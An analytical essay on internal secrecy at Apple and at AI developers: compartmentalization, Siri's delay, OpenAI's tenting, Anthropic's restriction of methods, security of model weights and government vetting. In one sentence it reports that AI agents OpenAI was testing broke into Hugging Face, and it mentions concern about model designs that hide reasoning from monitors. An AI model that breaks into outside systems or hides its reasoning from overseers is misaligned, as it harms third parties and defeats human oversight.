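Apple's practice of offering jobs without explaining the work ought to make hiring harder. A candidate who doesn't know what she will be working on can't judge whether it will suit or interest her. A manager who can't describe the problem may hire for general ability and miss the specialist he needs. Scott Forstall recruited for the first iPhone with little more than a promise of hard work, but he drew on people already at Apple, where his reputation and Jobs's helped a great deal.

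Luca described a similar system for secret projects years later. Engineers couldn't apply. Someone in leadership had to regard them as experts, so a reputation with directors and vice presidents helped. Projects staffed this way get people whom senior managers already know. An engineer without that kind of reputation won't hear about the project, even if she solved the same problem at her last company, and its leaders may never learn of her experience.

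Mentioning secrecy in a job advertisement doesn't seem to put people off by itself. In another experiment, Slepian and colleagues showed 771 employees an advertisement for one of four jobs, including software engineer. Half of the advertisements also said that the job involved highly confidential information and nondisclosure agreements. Readers of these expected to feel more isolated (by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale), but also to have higher status (0.38) and more meaningful work (0.25). They didn't expect more stress. However, the advertisements still explained what the job was, and the researchers didn't ask readers whether they would apply.

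None of this evidence shows that secrecy has made it hard for Apple to hire ordinary engineers. They have put up with it to work on products they admire, and few of them needed outsiders to know exactly what they had done. AI researchers build their careers on published papers, so they gave up much more under the same rules.

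## Whether secrecy slowed Apple's AI

In October 2015, Bloomberg published a report by Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, in which academics blamed secrecy for Apple's slow progress in artificial intelligence. Nearly ten years later, Apple postponed a major upgrade of Siri, which it released about 17 months after the planned date. The delay does not by itself prove that the academics were right.

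Secrecy could have slowed Apple in several ways, though. A ban on publishing can put off researchers the company wants to hire. Staff who can't talk freely at conferences learn less from outsiders. Teams that can't talk to each other may repeat work or build parts that don't fit together. Only the last of these effects comes from compartmentalization, so Apple could allow publishing and still keep its teams separate, which is roughly what it did in 2016.

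### The complaint in 2015

Clark's best-known sources were professors who trained the people Apple wanted to hire. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015) quoted Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto, who called Apple "off the scale in terms of secrecy". Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern AI, said the strongest researchers "don't want to go into a closed environment where it's all secret". They wanted to know who their colleagues would be, how much freedom they would have and whether they could remain part of the scientific community.

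Apple's researchers went to conferences but presented no papers and named their employer only if asked. Graham Taylor, a professor at the University of Guelph, said that Apple didn't even let new AI staff update their LinkedIn profiles. AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says* repeated Clark's report that Apple had published no AI research, while Google's researchers published regularly. It also cited unnamed sources from Clark's article, who said that Apple's AI staff had to lock their offices whenever they left and didn't know what similar teams inside the company were doing.

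The professors were good witnesses on hiring, because they watched their students choose between employers. They also had an interest in the matter, since universities benefit when companies publish. But they couldn't see how Apple's teams worked together, so the claim about internal secrecy rests on the unnamed sources. The article's only product example was Apple Maps, which Apple launched in 2012 to replace Google's service. Google had been collecting map data for years, and that head start alone could explain a poor launch.

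Secrecy had not stopped Apple from recruiting AI talent either. In 2015 the company was hiring dozens of people for AI work, and it had bought two AI startups, Perceptio and VocalIQ. Buying a startup brings in a whole team at once, including people who might never have applied to Apple. Clark's critics had no figures on whether the best of them stayed, or on how many candidates had turned Apple down.

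### Apple lets its researchers publish

Apple's executives defended the policy in August 2016, when they gave the journalist Steven Levy a rare look at the company's work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. According to iDownloadBlog's *A fascinating look at how artificial intelligence and machine learning work*, they told him that machine learning had cut Siri's error rate by about half. In Gruber's summary of Levy's article, most AI researchers wanted to publish, but Apple was attracting those who cared more about the products. Apple had already made one exception, allowing researchers to publish their work on differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to data so that a company can study its users as a group without learning much about any one of them. Apple hoped that the rest of the industry would copy it.

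The general policy changed less than four months later. At an AI conference in Barcelona in early December, Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced that the company would begin to publish and to talk more with academics. The purpose was to attract and keep talented researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). Engadget made the same guess in *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016), and noted that Apple would publish only what it considered safe to disclose. The month before, Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, had told a reporter that a closed approach could make it harder to hire the best people, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*.

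Apple did not become an open company immediately. On 6 December it held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference, and outsiders learned what was on the slides only because the news site Quartz obtained them (Feldman, 2016). Later that month, Reisinger (2016) reported the first result of the new policy in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*. In that paper, Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues described a way to make computer-generated pictures realistic enough to train image-recognition software. They had submitted it on 15 November, three weeks before Salakhutdinov spoke, so Apple had probably decided on the new policy internally by then.

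Apple's lifting of the publishing ban allows a rough test of the 2015 complaint. If the ban had been the main thing holding Apple back, its AI should have caught up somewhat in the following years. Former employees instead describe the years after 2018 as a time of confusion and missed chances. The test is weak, because a reputation for secrecy outlasts the rule that caused it, and researchers who avoided Apple before 2016 had by then built careers elsewhere. Still, a ban that Apple had lifted more than eight years earlier is unlikely to be the main cause of a delay in 2025.

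The new policy did little for communication inside Apple. Engineers could now read their colleagues' published papers, as anyone could, but Salakhutdinov announced nothing that would let them ask those colleagues what they were working on next.

### What former Siri staff blamed

The fullest accounts of what went wrong come from two reports by Wayne Ma of The Information. For the first, in 2023, he interviewed more than three dozen former employees of Apple's AI and machine-learning groups. According to MacRumors' summary, *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts*, they said the Siri team had "devolved into a mess" by 2018, with senior leaders fighting over territory and the assistant's direction.

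They also described much caution. Executives rejected proposals for longer conversations with Siri as gimmicky and hard to control. About 20 writers scripted many of its answers because Apple's leaders feared embarrassing replies. In 2019 the design team wanted near-perfect accuracy before Siri could answer questions using the web, and engineers spent months persuading the designers that a person didn't have to check every answer. The designers also refused several times to let users report a bad answer, because they wanted Siri to seem "all-knowing". Without those reports, the engineers had trouble finding out what Siri got wrong.

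The designers and engineers in these disputes knew what the other side was doing and disagreed about it at length. They could have had the same arguments at a company with no internal secrecy.

One complaint was that Siri's engineers couldn't get basic facts about the product, such as how many people used it or how often. The former employees said that Siri's leaders hadn't wanted to pay for tools to analyse usage, and that the team ignored the data it did receive. Although the complaint sounds like the result of a need-to-know rule, nobody in this account was refused the figures for lack of clearance.

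Apple also built Siri on technology that was slow to change. In 2023, the New York Times described a "clunky" database that made some changes take weeks, according to 9to5Mac. Opening the code to more engineers might have helped a little, since an outsider sometimes notices a better design, but a team busy with turf battles doesn't readily accept an outsider's advice.

In 2019 some engineers did try to start again with Blackbird, a lightweight Siri that would run on the iPhone and let app developers supply many of its functions. Demonstrations excited people who saw them. Two senior leaders on the Siri team preferred their own project, Siri X, which would move the existing assistant's processing onto the phone for the sake of privacy. Apple chose Siri X and assigned it the hundreds of employees who had been working on Blackbird. Siri X was mostly finished in 2021. The choice may have been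 a mistake, but the people who made it knew about both projects.

Some of the staff Apple lost in these years went where they could work on newer methods. Tim Cook personally tried to keep engineers who had modernized Apple's search technology, but they left for Google to build large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Former employees attributed such departures to slow decisions and Apple's conservative approach to new AI. These reasons differ from the ones Bengio gave in 2015, though a person can have both.

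### Changes of direction, privacy and too few chips

Ma's second report appeared in April 2025, a month after Apple admitted that the new Siri was late. Apple had shown the new Siri at its developers' conference in June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of new AI features. According to The Information, Siri's leaders kept changing their minds about the underlying technology. They considered a small model on the phone for simple jobs, such as setting an alarm, and a large one in Apple's data centres for harder jobs, such as booking a car to the user's next meeting. They called these Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse. Then they decided on a single large model in the data centres for everything, and later changed direction more than once. Some staff left in frustration.

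A change of this kind can force a team that has spent six months shrinking a model to fit on a phone to throw away much of that work when its leaders move everything to the data centre. Compartments could make this worse if the engineers learned of the decision late, but Ma's sources complained about the indecision itself.

The plan for one large model also conflicted with Apple's position on privacy. The company had spent years moving Siri onto the phone to send less personal data to its servers. 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s big Siri shake-up happened, per report* quotes Ma calling the position "militant", but his sources thought poor leadership mattered as much. By 2015, academics had already pointed out that machine learning needs large amounts of data and that Apple deliberately limited what it collected from iPhones.

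Apple's need-to-know rules guard against leaks of its plans, while its privacy rules protect customers from the company. The two are easy to confuse because both keep information from engineers. A company that collected little from its users would have run into the same shortage of data even if it had let every engineer read every file.

Money was another limit. In early 2023 the head of AI, John Giannandrea, asked for more GPUs, the specialized chips used to train AI models. *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover* (2025), a blog post that collects reactions to Ma's article of the same name, includes a summary of the New York Times's reporting on what followed. Cook approved a doubling of the chip budget, but Luca Maestri, then the finance chief, cut the increase to less than half of that. Apple's data centres held about 50,000 GPUs, all more than five years old, while Google, Microsoft and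 Meta were buying hundreds of thousands. Apple's AI team had to negotiate with other companies, including Google and Amazon, for computing power.

Bloomberg's own investigation in May 2025 reached a similar conclusion. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple's AI rollout has not gone very smoothly*, it found that Apple had been too cautious about buying GPUs, that rivals had bought up the supply, and that Apple trained its models much more slowly as a result. Nobody has suggested that secrecy affected the chip budget. The shortage alone could explain much of the gap between Apple's models and its competitors'.

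### Two groups with their own models

Apple hired Giannandrea from Google in 2018 and combined its separate AI teams under him. In theory that should have ended much of the isolation that Clark's sources had described three years earlier. It also created a large AI group separate from Craig Federighi's software group, which made the iPhone's operating system and decided what went into each update. AppleInsider's *Behind the scenes, Siri's failed iOS 18 upgrade*, a summary of Ma's report, says Siri's engineers had long felt like second-class citizens because the software group didn't prioritize their fixes. The software engineers thought the Siri team couldn't keep up with their new features.

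Federighi's group eventually gathered hundreds of its own machine-learning engineers, who built models separately from the AI group. It also built demos that controlled apps by voice without Siri, and the Siri team resented these demos. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the software engineers showed Federighi what similar technology could do for Apple. Giannandrea told employees that he didn't think chatbots added much value for users, according to MacRumors' *Report Reveals Internal Chaos Behind Apple's Siri Failure*.

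Two groups may duplicate each other's work because of secrecy or rivalry, and the main way to tell which is whether each group knows what the other is doing. Better information would have helped the groups David Black described, which didn't know that they were both looking for a packaging designer. Apple's AI and software groups look much more like rivals, because they already knew a good deal about each other. The Siri team knew about the voice demonstrations and objected to them. The software engineers knew that colleagues in the AI group had higher pay, faster promotions and longer holidays, and they called the group "AIMLess", a play on its initials, AI/ML.

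In 2023, a team proposed using large language models to help Siri recognize when a user was in distress. Robby Walker, who ran Siri under Giannandrea, said he would rather concentrate on the next release. The team pursued the idea without his knowledge, working with the software group's safety and location staff. It hid the work because he had turned it down, not because a need-to-know rule required it to. But closed projects are normal at Apple, so a manager has less reason to ask about one nearby. At Google in 2015, where engineers could read most of the company's code, Walker might have found the project.

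Open companies duplicate AI work too. Google had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023, and each knew about the other. Some of Apple's duplicated work was also useful. The software group's AI team, Intelligent Systems, was responsible for many of the Apple Intelligence features that had reached customers by April 2025, according to 9to5Mac's summary of Ma's report. Without this second team, Apple might have had fewer models but also fewer features to release.

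Neither group could settle the dispute because Federighi and Giannandrea both reported to Cook, who could not resolve disagreements about voice commands every week while running the whole company. Apple's functional structure explains why the rivalry lasted, and would have prolonged it even without secrecy between teams.

### The demonstration that surprised the Siri team

The best evidence against compartmentalization comes from Apple's June 2024 demonstration of Siri. Apple showed Siri finding the details of a mother's flight and lunch plans in a user's emails and messages, then planning the route. A former employee told Ma that this surprised members of the Siri team, who had never seen these features working. Only one new feature from the demonstration, a coloured glow around the edge of the screen, worked on Apple's test devices at the time. Apple had previously shown only features that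 already ran on test devices.

Apple disputes this account. Federighi said in June 2025 interviews that the company had filmed working software and later found its first design too unreliable to release. Both versions could be partly true if a small group had a working prototype that the rest of the Siri team had never seen. Compartmentalized teams would make that quite possible, as they did with the first iPhone's interface.

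If the former employee was right, the Siri engineers could have warned before the event that the features were a long way off, had someone asked them. Apple would then have announced a later date, or nothing at all, but the engineers wouldn't have finished the work any sooner. Keeping them in the dark could therefore have lengthened the delay between the promise and the release by making the promise too early, without making the release any later.

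Giannandrea also blamed Apple's marketing staff for overhyping unfinished features, according to Tom's Guide. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but it fits the former employee's account. Apple was due to release the new Siri in an iPhone update in April 2025. A few weeks before that, Federighi tried a test version on his own phone and found that important features didn't work. heise online's *AI and Siri problems*, which relayed this from Bloomberg's investigation, also quoted a member of the AI team who said, "This is a crisis." It is odd that the head of software found this out so late, but secrecy can't have been the obstacle by then, because he had the test version.

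### The 2025 reorganization and the Siri that followed

In March 2025 Cook took Siri away from Giannandrea because he had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products, Fortune (2025) reported, citing Bloomberg. He gave it to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and would now report to Federighi. The headset was supposed to use voice commands developed under a project called Link, and Rockwell had openly expressed frustration with Walker over it, according to The Decoder's *Talent drain and dysfunctional leadership*. Apple dropped most of the Link features because the Siri team couldn't build them.

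Federighi also changed the rule on outside technology. In 2023, managers had told engineers to use other companies' models only for comparison with Apple's own, which did much worse than OpenAI's. Federighi told Siri's engineers to do whatever it took to build the best features, even if that meant using open-source models from other companies. The old rule had more to do with control over Apple's products than with secrecy, since Apple can license technology under a confidentiality agreement, as it does with suppliers.

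Apple then took away Giannandrea's responsibilities in stages. Walker told his staff that the situation was "ugly" and "embarrassing", and Gurman reported the following month that a breakup of the AI group looked more likely. In December 2025, Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the next spring. His replacement as head of AI reports to Federighi, so both sides of the old rivalry are now under one person, who reports to the chief executive.

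The delayed Siri reached the public in September 2026, about two weeks after John Ternus succeeded Cook. Apple built it on its own models, which it developed with Google using Gemini technology, according to International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul*. It can hold a conversation and search a user's messages, emails and calendar. It is still labelled a beta, users have to opt in, and some must join a waiting list. At first it worked only in English. Its full features require an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model with a comparable chip. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, wrote after a month with an earlier test version that it did all the main things he had wanted, though he writes for a site devoted to Apple.

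Apple did all this without giving up its internal secrecy rules. Its complaint against OpenAI, filed two months before the release, still described the need-to-know rule. Apple may have relaxed the rules for its AI staff without mentioning it in court, but nobody has reported that. If compartments had been the main obstacle, a change of managers and a partnership with Google shouldn't have been enough to release the product.

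This argument is weaker than it looks, because Apple finished partly by using Google's technology and so hasn't shown that it can now build its own quickly. Apple also changed its leadership and its rule on outside models at about the same time, so it isn't clear from the release which change mattered most.

### How much of the delay to blame on compartments

According to the press summaries, dozens of former AI employees told Ma about feuds, timid managers, changes of plan and privacy limits, but none blamed the need-to-know rule. This is some evidence that the rule didn't slow the work, since people who have left Apple are usually willing to complain about its secrecy, but it isn't conclusive. Employees who have spent years under a rule may stop noticing it, and few engineers can name a colleague who would have helped them if he had known about their problem. A reporter who asks why a product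 failed will also hear more about arguments between executives than about questions that nobody asked.

On this evidence, compartmentalization probably explains a small part of the delay. It may have let Apple promise the new Siri too early, and it made it easier for a team to keep working without Walker's knowledge. The chip budget, the changes of technical direction and the fight between the two groups each explain more, and an open codebase would not have prevented any of them. Apple may well have lost good researchers before 2016 because of its ban on publishing, a different kind of secrecy, but no one has shown how many.

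A larger role for secrecy can't be ruled out, because it could have made the rivalry harder for Cook to see. He depended on what the two groups' leaders chose to tell him. If other engineers had been able to compare the two groups' models, somebody might have told him sooner which ones worked.

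## How AI developers restrict knowledge among their own staff

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI tightened the rules on what its employees could know while it was developing o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

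The Financial Times described these rules in July 2025. OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, attributes the newspaper's report to several people close to the company, who called the practice "tenting". An employee admitted to a tent has been "read in", a government secrecy term that means roughly what "disclosed" means at Apple.

### Tenting at OpenAI

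OpenAI's tenting covered sensitive algorithms and new products, according to Gülen's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025). These match the categories used for Apple, algorithmic secrets and product plans. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that the restrictions applied to code, data and conversations between teams.

OpenAI added other controls that do more to protect model weights. It kept some systems offline and blocked the rest from connecting to outside networks without approval. It also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* merged the two sets of measures and described o1 as the product of offline, tented research zones. The other summaries treat them separately, which is more plausible because keeping a computer offline stops files from leaving the building but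 doesn't stop colleagues from talking to each other.

Staff complained about the tents. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Suppose an engineer has to prepare servers for a new model and needs to know how much memory it will use. Under an all-or-nothing rule, OpenAI must either show her the whole training method or leave her to guess. The same person said that OpenAI had since improved the system by giving more people access to what they needed and not to the rest, which is closer to need-to-know as governments define it.

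City AM also reported that teams were frustrated and collaboration had slowed. As with Apple, nobody has published figures for the slowdown, and the complaints come from people who chose to talk to a newspaper.

OpenAI began tightening its rules in the summer of 2024, although most of the coverage presented them as a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released a strong and cheap rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Tents offer little protection against distillation, since the imitator only needs answers that any customer can get. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wasn't responding to any particular incident, but DeepSeek may have persuaded OpenAI's leaders to spend more on security in general, as the newspaper's sources said.

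### A former engineer's account

Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, including the months when the company introduced its tents. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a post on his website, French-Owen (2025) called the company "a very secretive place" and said he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Staff communicated almost entirely on Slack, a workplace chat service, which OpenAI had divided into a handful of workspaces with different permissions. The company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than most other information. He attributed the secrecy to outside scrutiny, since the press regularly broke news about OpenAI before the company had announced it to its own employees.

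Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* compared OpenAI's secrecy with Apple's. The comparison fits secrecy towards outsiders, but much of French-Owen's post describes a company that worked in nearly the opposite way to Apple. OpenAI kept most of its code in one giant shared repository, though French-Owen didn't say whether every engineer could read all of it. When his team needed experienced engineers to finish Codex, a tool that writes software, it asked ChatGPT's managers and got two engineers the next day. The team built Codex in seven weeks.

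He also found a lot of duplicated work. Three or four prototypes of Codex circulated inside OpenAI before it chose to launch one, and he saw about half a dozen separate code libraries for tasks such as managing queues. Teams started projects without asking permission, and no central group planned the code.

French-Owen did not mention tenting in his post. He worked mainly on products and may never have encountered a tent, or he may have chosen not to describe one. His post began by saying that it contained no trade secrets. He left on good terms and wrote mostly with affection, so his account helps balance those of the Financial Times's sources. Both accounts could well be accurate, because the company may have restricted a few projects while keeping its ordinary engineering open.

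### The shared code in 2026

In November 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, which The Indian Express carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. They said that anyone who could open the company's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some of OpenAI's research documentation was on Slack and GitHub.

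OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one holds neither the model weights nor critical details of its models. If so, weights have had the strongest protection, key methods have had some, and ordinary product code has had the least. The company's answer doesn't contradict the employees, who were talking about many projects, not all. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a reader could learn from the shared repository.

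The shared repository's size and disorder used to offer some protection, because an intruder might not have found anything valuable in it, but an AI agent can now search that much material. Prosecutors alleged a small example of such a search in October 2026, when they charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. They said he had also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers didn't respond to Reuters. In principle, a company that gives its staff such a tool has to limit it to each user's own permissions, because an employee who had access to a thousand documents but time to read only ten can now search them all.

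Broad access also helps outsiders, because an intruder who takes over an employee's account can read whatever that employee can. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said that three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Compartments limit the damage from a stolen password just as they limit the damage from a dishonest engineer. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model from Slack, and OpenAI said that he had seen only the channels open to the whole company. OpenAI meant this as reassurance, but it also suggests that all its staff could read those details at the time.

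According to Reuters, former staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about this since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI changed course that summer, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one of Reuters's sources said.

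In the same month, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote publicly in *The Defender's Window* that the company was adopting "least privilege", the rule that each account gets only the permissions its task requires. It was also using its own models to search for accounts with too much access. Need-to-know usually covers people and projects, while least privilege also covers programs and AI agents, which can misuse a permission as easily as a person can.

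Extra access can be a burden for the person who has it. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, said the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the email almost a year earlier, that it didn't, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republished a Wall Street Journal report, covered her dismissal and those of two colleagues.

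The colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were suspected of leaking information about the internal designs of OpenAI's models, which the Journal called one of the company's most closely guarded secrets. All three deny sharing confidential information. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The dispute is about alleged sharing with outsiders, chiefly an AI safety researcher with whom two of them had exchanged messages on Signal, an encrypted app.

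But the case also shows a little of how research staff talked among themselves. In the summer Balesni had posted a proposal in a Slack channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist. It asked companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it. Staff can debate a proposal like that only if they know something about the designs. Korbak said that since the firings colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, they are probably saying less than the rules allow, as Apple's engineers did when they weren't sure who was cleared.

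### Compute multipliers at Anthropic

Anthropic compartmentalized its methods earlier than OpenAI is known to have done. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the policy on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. Anthropic uses the term "compute multipliers" for discoveries about a model's design that make training more efficient, because they have the same effect as owning more chips. The company told people about a given multiplier only if they needed to know. It had introduced the restriction over the previous few months, when it had about 150 employees.

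Amodei compared the arrangement with intelligence services and resistance cells, much as Lashinsky had described Apple. Amodei said only a very small number of people could leak every secret, though a larger number could leak one. He thought a company of a thousand people who all knew everything was certain to have both a leaker and a spy.

Multipliers suit compartmentalization because their effects compound. If a developer has ten multipliers, each equivalent to 20 percent more computing power, and they combine without interfering, together they are equivalent to about six times the power (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). Hiring an engineer who knows one of them would give a rival a 20 percent gain, while hiring one who knows all ten would cut the rival's computing bill by about five-sixths. But someone has to put all ten into the same training run, so the people who run the largest training jobs will know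 most of them, however carefully the company divides them among other staff.

Amodei was much less confident about weights. Asked whether Anthropic could stop a state that made stealing them its top priority, he said, "No. They would succeed." He said the company wanted an attack to cost more than training an equivalent model but hadn't got there yet. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic announced that two people now had to authorize access to weights and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. These are the company's own statements, and the 2023 interview is informal, but they consistently describe Anthropic as restricting methods to staff who need them and weights through technical controls.

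Evidence from 2026 suggests that Anthropic still considers methods harder to keep secret. In October it agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except in categories it said had a high risk of leaking, including model architectures (how a model's parts connect). The evaluators could therefore use Anthropic's internal tools without learning how it designs its models.

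A security startup called Cathedral Systems claimed in late October that it had hacked into Anthropic and accessed Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the data included some business contact information and basic user account records. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither includes the number of employees who could read those channels. If Cathedral is right, Anthropic kept at least some of its methods in writing where one compromised account could reach them.

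### Google DeepMind, Meta and Safe Superintelligence

Less is public about the other large developers. The 2015 account of Google's open repository predates the Gemini models and doesn't show who may now read their training code. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some important papers for six months, but that delay hides methods only from outsiders. Google also faces a danger from insiders. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about its AI technology for the benefit of China.

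Meta gathered many of its AI researchers in a separate superintelligence group in 2025. Such a group has its own managers and often its own rooms, and both can reduce how much other staff hear. The separation alone doesn't show that Meta forbids the group to discuss its methods with colleagues. A company may also separate people to help them focus, or to pay them differently without arguments.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is secretive even for an AI developer. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company made job candidates leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals before entering the office. The rule keeps visitors from recording or photographing what they see, but it isn't evidence that the company restricts what its employees can learn about each other's work. With few employees and no product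 on sale, the company may have little reason to do so.

### Why weights are easier to lock away than methods

Researchers rarely need their own copy of a model's weights. They can study how the model behaves by sending it questions or by running experiments on the company's computers, which load the weights and return the results. Barring everyone from copying the weights to a laptop therefore hinders their work very little.

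The size of a model's weights also helps protect them if the company limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. At 100 megabits a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours, during which somebody might notice. At 10 gigabits a second, it would take less than 15 minutes.

Most research doesn't involve the valuable weights. French-Owen described how ideas at OpenAI started as small experiments, and the promising ones went into a bigger training run. A small model built for an experiment is worth little to a thief, so researchers can handle its weights freely.

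Methods are different because researchers have to understand them to improve on them. If one team finds that a new way of ordering the training data makes large models unstable, and the company hides the finding, another team may choose the same order and spend three weeks looking for a fault in its own code. A researcher can use a secret model through an interface, but she can't use a secret method that way because she needs to know the idea itself. A cap on data doesn't protect methods either, because a method can be very short. Amodei said some of Anthropic's secrets were like "a one line equation".

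A need-to-know rule also requires somebody to decide in advance who needs to know, which is hard in research. French-Owen wrote that good ideas at OpenAI could come from anywhere and that it often wasn't clear beforehand which would work out. He thought the best research managers connected many separate efforts and combined them in a larger model. It is easier to write a business justification for telling the battery team about a microphone than for telling a colleague you don't know about a half-finished experiment in case it gives her an idea. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture partly for this reason, and partly because the people they want to hire come from universities, where machine-learning scientists discuss their work openly.

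Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its weights, so a rule that two people must approve each request will slow them down. Limits on weights and limits on methods reinforce each other to some extent. A thief with the weights can infer part of the architecture, because the layout of the file follows the design of the model, but as Amodei pointed out, the thief would still need talented people to use the weights. A developer that protected only its methods would lose much of the benefit if the weights got out.

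### Advice from outside, and orders from Washington

Outside guidance first focused on model weights. In May 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report advised developers to reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights, keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and set up programmes to detect insider threats. Restricting access to weights is easier than restricting knowledge of methods, because a company can sharply cut the number of people with access while its researchers continue to use the model. The report left open how many of those researchers should know the methods.

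OpenAI has since listed insider threats among the risks it invests in countering, in a security document for its government partnerships. By July 2025 it had also tightened staff vetting, which Amodei's 2023 remarks on need-to-know did not address.

The US government has become involved in both vetting and access. In June 2026 a national security memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies to protect their most advanced models, including by helping to vet staff, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

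A week later the Commerce Department ordered that, from 12 June, Anthropic would need a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models everywhere and cut off its own foreign employees too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. The order applied to use of the finished models, so it didn't directly protect any of the three kinds of secret. It also ignored what anyone's work required. A foreign engineer could lose access to a model she had helped to build, though the order would have let an American colleague use it without any need to.

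Homeland Security Newswire argued for a published framework that would vet foreign staff according to the risk of their particular access. Such a framework would bring back the question of whether staff need their access, which the June order skipped. It would also have to cover methods, because an engineer who sees source code or the results of a test for weapons knowledge may learn controlled information even if the model itself is unrestricted.

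OpenAI has applied a version of need-to-know to the outsiders who inspect it. In November 2026 it named four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, that would assess its models and safeguards from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access "based on what each evaluation needs", which can include source code, training data, talks with researchers and checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training. The promised access is wider than Anthropic's offer to METR, which excluded architectures, though source code that a company selects for an evaluation may reveal much less than the code its own engineers use. OpenAI had earlier redacted some of the findings that METR could share from a pilot project. An assessor studying why a model hides its reasoning may well need to know how OpenAI designed it,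 but OpenAI will decide whether the evaluation requires that information.

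## What Apple's example can show about AI developers

People draw opposite lessons from Apple. Some point to its success and conclude that an AI developer can hide projects from its own staff and still prosper. Others point to the late arrival of the new Siri and conclude that it can't. Both arguments are easier to test with their premises written out. The argument from Apple's success goes like this:

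1. For decades, Apple has hidden its unreleased products from most of its own engineers.
2. Apple has been extremely successful while doing so.
3. AI developers resemble Apple in the things that determine what internal secrecy costs.
4. Therefore AI developers can afford internal secrecy.

The argument from Siri's delay goes like this:

1. Apple's need-to-know rules kept its AI teams from learning about one another's work.
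2. Apple fell behind its competitors in AI.
3. The rules were a main cause of this.
4. AI developers under similar rules would fall behind too.
5. Therefore AI developers can't afford internal secrecy.

### Apple's success as evidence

Former employees, the FBI and Apple's own lawyers have described how Apple hides unreleased products from its engineers. But nobody has shown that it hides its source code in the same way, and in 2005 one iPod engineer could apparently read most of his product's code. An AI developer that divided its whole codebase might therefore go further than Apple. A defender of the argument could reply that Apple's known restrictions were already severe. Many engineers worked on the first iPhone without seeing its real interface, and the iPhone still became one of the best-selling products in history.

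Apple has prospered, but its success is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. Pike's blog post *The Rise of Transparency* lists Apple, Palantir and Oracle as companies that moved towards need-to-know as they grew, and Netflix, Stripe and Shopify as companies that tried to stay open. All six have done well. A list of famous companies also leaves out the secretive ones that failed. Still, Apple has lived with secrecy for decades, which is enough to show that it isn't always fatal, whether or not it helped Apple.

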